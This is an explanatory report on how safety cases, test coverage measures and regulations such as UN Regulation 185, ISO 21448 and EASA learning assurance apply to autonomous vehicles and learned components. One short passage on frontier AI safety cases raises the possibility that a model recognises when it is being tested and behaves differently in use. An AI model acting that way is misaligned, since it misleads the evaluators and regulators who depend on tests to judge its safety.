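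The second method covers the complete machine and its surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides the argument between operation inside and outside the defined conditions.

The part about operation outside those conditions is useful when a car meets snow it was not designed for. Developers must show that the car recognises when it is leaving its permitted conditions, has a strategy for limiting the risk outside them, and stays safe while crossing the boundary. A coverage figure for the permitted conditions does not support any of these claims.

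The July 2026 version of SACE separates three claims about testing that people often treat as one: the system passed the tests, the tests were sufficient, and the testing was trustworthy. A coverage figure is evidence for the second. Developers must justify their coverage of the safety requirements, the features of the environment and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and edge cases, which are rare and hard to predict but potentially very harmful.

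SACE gives no target for any of them. Rob Alexander, who co-wrote SACE, also co-wrote the original proposal for situation coverage. SACE acknowledges that the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems makes any amount of testing harder to justify, and it assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". Developers must therefore make these judgements themselves, though SACE shows them where the judgements belong in the argument.

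### What outsiders can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part of an emergency braking system. Both the case and the software are public, so anyone can trace a claim to the data and rerun the tests. This openness is a good model for industry. But SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under deliberately narrow conditions, so its safety there is not evidence that a car would be safe on a city street.

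Waymo's process covers real taxis, but outsiders can see much less of it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company aims to avoid unreasonable risk, reviews the system before deployment, and then monitors whether it meets the measures used to approve it. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the later version, in which Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria in several layers, keeps revising its assessment as experience grows, and uses a separate Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the claims, arguments and evidence deserve trust.

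Outsiders can judge from Waymo's descriptions whether its process is sensible. The descriptions don't include the full argument and test results for a particular release, so outsiders can't use them to check which situations Waymo tested or why it considered them enough. The public can check how the vehicles perform on the road through Waymo's crash data, recall filings and reports from the cities where it operates.

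The school bus violations show the limits of checking only results. Nobody outside Waymo could tell whether its safety case for the August 2025 update included a claim about school buses. A well-organised case would link each claim to the software it depends on, so a change to how the car predicts other road users would prompt a review of the rule about making way for buses. If that link was missing, an independent reader might have noticed the gap before the schools' cameras recorded the violations.

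### The Nimrod disaster and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and that a careful one could have prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Many people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

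Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the HETE-2 satellite study, considers this a weakness of the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also lists confirmation bias and a lack of guidance on building good arguments among the published criticisms.

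Defenders of safety cases can adopt much of her advice without giving them up. Eliminative argumentation makes the search for doubts part of the method. Under AMLAS, a separate team collects test data meant to break the network, and the developers do not see those data. Haddon-Cave himself proposed making safety cases shorter and more accessible, and renaming them "risk cases", rather than abolishing them. Replacing the argument with a coverage target would not remove the bias either, because a team that wants a good score can choose items that are easy to cover. But none of these remedies works if the people looking for doubts know that management has already fixed the release date.

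### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker might want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims and experts are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95%, and if no two can be false together, it could be zero. The result therefore depends on how the claims are related, which is seldom known. Splitting one claim into several can also lower the calculated probability, so a more careful argument may appear weaker.

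Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined proposed methods for such calculations in a 2017 paper that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites. They showed the methods could give implausible results and found that proponents usually supported the methods with an illustrative example rather than an experiment or a study of past cases.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein suggest a simpler score, the number of doubts the team has removed out of all those it identified, such as 8 of 10. Like other coverage measures, this score leaves out anything nobody listed. A team could also raise it by adding doubts that are easy to remove. In this example, the two unresolved doubts are more useful to a reader than the score, because either could be serious enough to stop the release.

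### Assessors who depend on the developer

An independent assessor is supposed to catch what the developer missed, but usually relies on the developer for documents, data and access to the system, and sometimes for payment. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that it had supported BAE Systems' work without having read the reports.

*SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report on autonomous vehicles, points out that safety cases typically express the judgement of expert committees, and that a clear structure does not remove the uncertainty in that judgement. An assessor who shares the developers' training may accept the same doubtful assumption.

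Assessors would depend less on the developer's evidence if they could choose some tests themselves and run them on the release version. At the crossing, they might add conditions the developer left out, such as a police officer directing traffic. A failure would be a rebutting defeater for the claim about behaviour, and strong evidence that the developer's list was incomplete. Someone would still have to give assessors access and the power to delay a release.

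### Whether safety cases improve decisions

The evidence that safety cases lead to better decisions is thin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Those opinions deserve some weight, because practitioners see problems that never reach the public. But people who have spent months building a case have a motive to believe that it was worthwhile.

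Accident records can't easily show whether safety cases make systems safer. Industries that use safety cases also have regulators, trained engineers and other safeguards, so a good record could be due to any of these. Nimrod is one clear failure, but it doesn't show how often the method fails or what would have happened without a safety case.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which all assessors see the same test results for a set of simulated cars, but half the assessors get a structured argument and the rest get a plain report. Some cars would have a planted fault, and some test suites would omit an important condition. If the structured argument helped, the assessors who had it would reject more of the unsafe cars without rejecting more of the safe ones. The experiment would also show whether a polished argument makes assessors too trusting, which is a version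 of Leveson's worry.

### Frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now propose safety cases too, as OpenAI did in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). Researchers in conventional safety engineering have joined the discussion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argue that a safety case should cover the whole system around a model. Frontier developers must also decide which items their tests should cover, and this is harder for them because the crossing has only ten conditions, while a general-purpose model can receive almost any text and may carry out long tasks with other software. If a model refuses 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests, the developer still has to show that those requests resemble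 the ones that determined people will make. The model must also behave in use as it did in the tests, and it may not if it can recognise when it is being tested.

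## What standards and regulators require

Regulators have started to require evidence of coverage for driverless cars, but none of the main texts sets a figure for how much is enough. UN rules adopted in June 2026 leave manufacturers to choose a coverage measure, set a target and defend both in a safety case. Aviation authorities are taking a similar approach to neural networks on aircraft. Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure that regulators in either field could adopt. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes research on testing driverless cars as fragmented.

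### The ISO standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that a system causes while working as designed. Uber's crash in Tempe is an example, because no part of the system had failed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, for instance through road driving or randomly varied simulations.

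Ordinary coverage measures suit only known scenarios, because nobody can calculate a percentage of an unknown total. For unknown scenarios, the Good-Turing estimate of how often new types of scenario will appear is more useful. ISO 21448 leaves developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable and how much testing would show that a system meets it.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, helps developers build the list. It groups hazards by whether they come from perception (low sun blinding a camera), surrounding traffic (a car cutting in) or control of the vehicle (a gust of wind). Working from causes gives developers a better reason to think their list is complete than collecting past accidents would. But the groups are so broad that a team could test many scenarios in each and still miss a cause.

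A newer standard, ISO 34505, deals with coverage more directly. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), applies to systems that perform the whole driving task. BSI says it includes methods for evaluating how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. A change request in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, proposes citing ISO 34502 for assessing scenario coverage and ISO 34505 for generating test cases.

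ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in vehicles. Under it, developers specify what the data for a learned component must contain, check the data for gaps and use the results in a safety argument. This is close to the AMLAS method from the University of York. With either, a condition missing from the specification will not show up as a gap in the data.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole system, from design to monitoring after release. BSI published the British edition, *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, in May 2025. The standard applies to level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and level 4 systems, which don't need one. BSI notes that it exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. The companies with the most experience on public roads may therefore not need to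 apply it to their current systems.

None of these documents sets a percentage that every developer must reach. They are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for another group that includes the United States, Canada and China. Both apply to vehicles that can perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD).

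Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describe the manufacturers' main duties:

- run an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, including suppliers' work
- submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk
- support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests
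- monitor vehicles in use and report on their safety to the authorities

The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. Mondaq lists a ban on AI that modifies itself, so the version on the road should remain the one the manufacturer tested until the next update.

The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a proposal to clarify that this is a general concept and that manufacturers should explain how they apply it. Whether a simulated crash counts as a failure can depend on how they do so. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, while one who takes a full second to react needs about 17 metres. If the automated car hits the pedestrian, it fails by comparison with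 the first driver but not the second. Manufacturers therefore influence the test oracle as well as the list of items to cover.

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the texts rely more on the management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, also notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance figure.

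### What "reasonable coverage" could mean

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes or paraphrases the provisions on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in how strictly readers interpret the provisions.

| Paragraph | What it requires, according to Foretellix |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including ones where the car needs its fallback |
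| 7.3.2.16(a) | The test plans explain how the scenarios give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The test evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions and events, including conditions beyond the ODD |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessors check that simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessors check the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance |

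The second of these provisions, as Foretellix quotes it, also calls for the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". A manufacturer must therefore choose its own coverage measure and target.

The choice makes a large difference at the crossing without signals, which had ten conditions with four values each. If every combination of values is possible, three manufacturers could all report 100% coverage after very different amounts of testing.

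| Chosen measure | Items to cover | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 4 |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 24 |
| Three-way combinations | 7,680 | 112 |

The four tests that cover every value include only 180 of the 720 pairs of values, or 25%. An approval authority could reject such thin evidence as unreasonable, but the manufacturer could reply that it had met its target and that the regulation sets no other. The outcome would depend on the assessor's judgement.

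Foretellix also cites an annex that allows coverage to be measured on both the scenarios that go into a test and the abilities the car demonstrates during it. This resembles the distinction between macro and micro situation coverage. Measuring the car's abilities is more informative because it ties coverage to a test oracle. Foretellix recommends measuring both.

When a manufacturer combines simulation, track and road tests, a pair of conditions tested only in a poor simulation may not deserve full credit. Suppose the manufacturer covers all 720 pairs in simulation, but the simulator does not reproduce icy roads well. Ice can be paired with four values of each of the other nine conditions, so 36 pairs include it. Without them, coverage falls to 95%. Four track tests on ice could cover those 36 pairs if each of the other nine conditions took a different value in each test.

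To make this adjustment, assessors have to know what the simulator does badly. An amendment to the GTR proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The UN rules require road tests and monitoring in service, both of which involve driving, so Foretellix goes too far when it says that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". However, a mileage figure alone doesn't show which conditions the car has met.

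### The guidance document

A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. On 30 April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the paragraph on combined coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could judge coverage by four things and the ways they depend on one another:

- the operating environment
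- the car's behavioural competencies, such as responding to pedestrians
- the types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

According to a footnote in the proposal, none of these can robustly document coverage alone. The mention of dependencies is important because a test on a dark road and a test with a pedestrian at a crosswalk could each fill a gap in a separate list, yet neither would include someone crossing a dark road away from a crosswalk, as happened in Tempe.

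Traffic rules usefully supplement the measures researchers have concentrated on. A tester who read through American traffic law would find the duty to wait for a stopped school bus, and could list it even if no recorded crash involved a school bus.

The Commission made another proposal on the same day. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, and removes references to statistical methods for deciding sample size. Caution about such methods is reasonable because the 3/r rule works only for tests drawn at random from realistic conditions. But removing the references makes it easier to present a small number of tests as sufficient. Even if 30 random tests of a fallback all succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 10% of the time.

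These were proposals, and the guidance has been revised several times since April. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows a plan for the World Forum to discuss the document in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version dated 13 November for that discussion.

### When the rules take effect

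The World Forum voted for Regulation 185 in June 2026, but it was not yet in force in November. The United Nations notified the countries concerned on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that notice, by 30 January 2027, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the date of adoption. A country that objects is not bound by it, and a country that agrees to it can still give notice that it will not apply it from that date.

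WAM reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which does not match the UN notice for Regulation 185. Unless the timetable changes, authorities will have to apply the regulation for several weeks before the World Forum can adopt the final guidance.

GTR 26 has a different legal effect, since it does not bind a car manufacturer until a country adopts it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that once the World Forum endorses a GTR, each country in the group is expected to begin the process of putting all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

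### The United States, the European Union and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, can investigate and seek recalls afterwards, as it did over Waymo and school buses. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR, including on whether its tests were feasible, whether it conflicted with existing American standards and how it might affect innovation. The request did not commit the United States to adopting the regulation.

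NHTSA has since started updating its voluntary guidance. A presentation of its plans, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes possible chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so a final, combined version is unlikely before then. A chapter on testing could recommend a coverage measure, but following it would still be voluntary.

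The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is expected to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon. Manufacturers would then need approval under that regulation to sell vehicles of level 3 or above in the EU.

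The EU's rules also let manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, is only an example. The American road death rate in 2013 was about 2.7 times as high, assuming an average speed of 25 mph.

By the 3/r rule, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the European figure. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Manufacturers who choose this criterion therefore cannot show that they meet it by driving before release, and they need other evidence. The guidance includes a voluntary appendix on generating scenarios and covering the ODD.

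Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is writing mandatory national standards based on the GTR, with more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems. If these standards include a fixed list of scenarios or a minimum coverage figure, other regulators will be able to see how well that works.

### Work left for later

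The countries behind the UN rules have begun a second phase of work, with draft changes due by January 2029. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs found that Regulation 185's requirements for manufacturers don't fully match the checks it sets for assessors, with some items appearing in only one of the two. Coverage appears in both, but differences in wording could lead a manufacturer and an assessor to expect different evidence.

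Japan wants the second phase to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, and lists poor reproducibility among its concerns. Test coverage relies on a tested situation having a stable result. In the simulation study described earlier, all four end-to-end autopilots sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one. An assessor learns less from testing one point in a range on such a system than on a consistent one.

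Regulators also haven't settled how to handle software updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would regulate how a company develops and changes its models. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, this would remove the need for product-specific AI tests and for new approval of each model update. That would save a lot of work, but Waymo's school bus problem appeared after an update to how its cars predicted other road users. A good management process would have to identify which earlier tests such a change had made unreliable.

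Reports from vehicles in use could reveal situations missing from the tests, but only if the reporting rules cover near misses and traffic violations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance contains templates with thresholds for reporting critical occurrences. These thresholds may determine whether a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone triggers a report.

The European Commission tested how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, using human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could flag many close encounters automatically, but they would miss a violation that brought nobody close to the car.

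### Learning assurance in aviation

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which adapts the DO-178C process to components that learn from data. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not the most autonomous systems, which act without human supervision.

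The process has two rounds of verification. In the first, engineers define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, collect data that cover them, train the model and check it on separate data. In the second, they convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft and check that it still meets its requirements.

In place of structural coverage, engineers have to show that the data cover the defined operating conditions (completeness) and reflect how often those conditions occur (representativeness). They also have to show that the model performs well on new data and that its outputs remain acceptable when inputs change slightly or conditions are unfavourable.

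EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could be in use than in testing. One standard way to calculate such a limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If N test images are drawn independently from the conditions of use, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most ε higher than the measured rate when:

N ≥ ln(20) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point, N is about 15,000. For a tenth of a percentage point, it is 1.5 million.

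Even with this calculation, completeness needs a separate check, because a random sample can easily miss a rare but dangerous condition. The measured error rate could be accurate on average even if the model always fails in that condition.

Learning assurance also has no equivalent of the way structural coverage exposes functions that nobody asked for.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983. It was scheduled for publication at the end of 2026, more than five years after their gap analysis. Its first edition is meant for models whose training ends before they enter service. Authorities would still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules, as they have with DO-178C.

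### How the texts compare

The table compares these texts with the most demanding level of DO-178C.

| Text | What must be covered | Measure | Target | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A | Requirements and code | Requirements coverage, statement, decision and MC/DC | 100%, with every gap resolved | Aviation authority |
| ISO 21448 | Known hazardous scenarios, and the risk from unknown ones | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer or its assessor |
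| ISO 34502 | Foreseeable hazards from perception, traffic and vehicle control | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer or its assessor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data for the learned component | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer or its assessor |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety objectives of the whole system | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer or its assessor |
| UN Regulation 185 | The ODD and its boundaries | Manufacturer's choice | "Reasonable" | Approval authority |
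| GTR 26 | The ODD and its boundaries | Manufacturer's choice | "Reasonable" | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Normal, critical and failure scenarios, and ODD boundaries | Manufacturer's choice | Manufacturer's own acceptance criteria | Approval authority |
| EASA learning assurance | Data across the component's operating conditions | Applicant's choice | Set for each component | EASA |

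Only DO-178C specifies both the coverage measures and the target. It can do this because a program's requirements and code are finite lists that the certification authority can inspect. The newer documents start from a list that the developer writes, such as the operational design domain (ODD).

### Flexibility and comparability

There are good arguments for leaving the choice to manufacturers. A delivery robot on a campus and a lorry on a motorway need different lists of situations. The evidence for any one coverage measure is weak, so a regulation requiring, say, 90% neuron coverage would have made companies spend money on achieving a figure that is poor evidence of safety. A fixed list of scenarios could also encourage manufacturers to tune their cars to that list.

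Car manufacturers broadly welcomed the UN rules. Their international association, OICA, said at the March meeting that the rules bridge the two groups of countries' different approval systems, though it wanted further harmonisation.

This flexibility is most problematic where countries recognise one another's approvals. Under the agreement behind Regulation 185, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in another without a second approval. If one authority accepts coverage of single values and another requires coverage of three-way combinations, a manufacturer has an incentive to apply to the first. Its cars could then be driven in the second country on evidence that the authority there would have rejected. UL 4600, the safety case standard without a pass mark, allows similar differences, but meeting it does not give a manufacturer the right to sell in other countries.

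Regulators could make approvals easier to compare without setting a universal pass mark. They could require every manufacturer to report coverage of the same short list of conditions, both singly and in pairs, alongside whatever measure it prefers. The manufacturer with four tests in the earlier example would then have to report 100% for single values and 25% for pairs, and an authority elsewhere would see the difference.

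DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, has done some of the groundwork for a common report by publishing a finite list of functional scenarios. It chose broad descriptions to help cover the range of possible events, and included many kinds of vulnerable road user instead of concentrating on collisions between two vehicles. Functional scenarios leave out exact speeds and distances, so a common report would also need agreed ranges for those values.

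In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If countries use it to share failures found in service, the shared scenarios could include situations that one manufacturer has met and others have not thought of. Assessors could also keep some test cases secret and vary them between approvals, so that manufacturers could not prepare their cars only for the published list.
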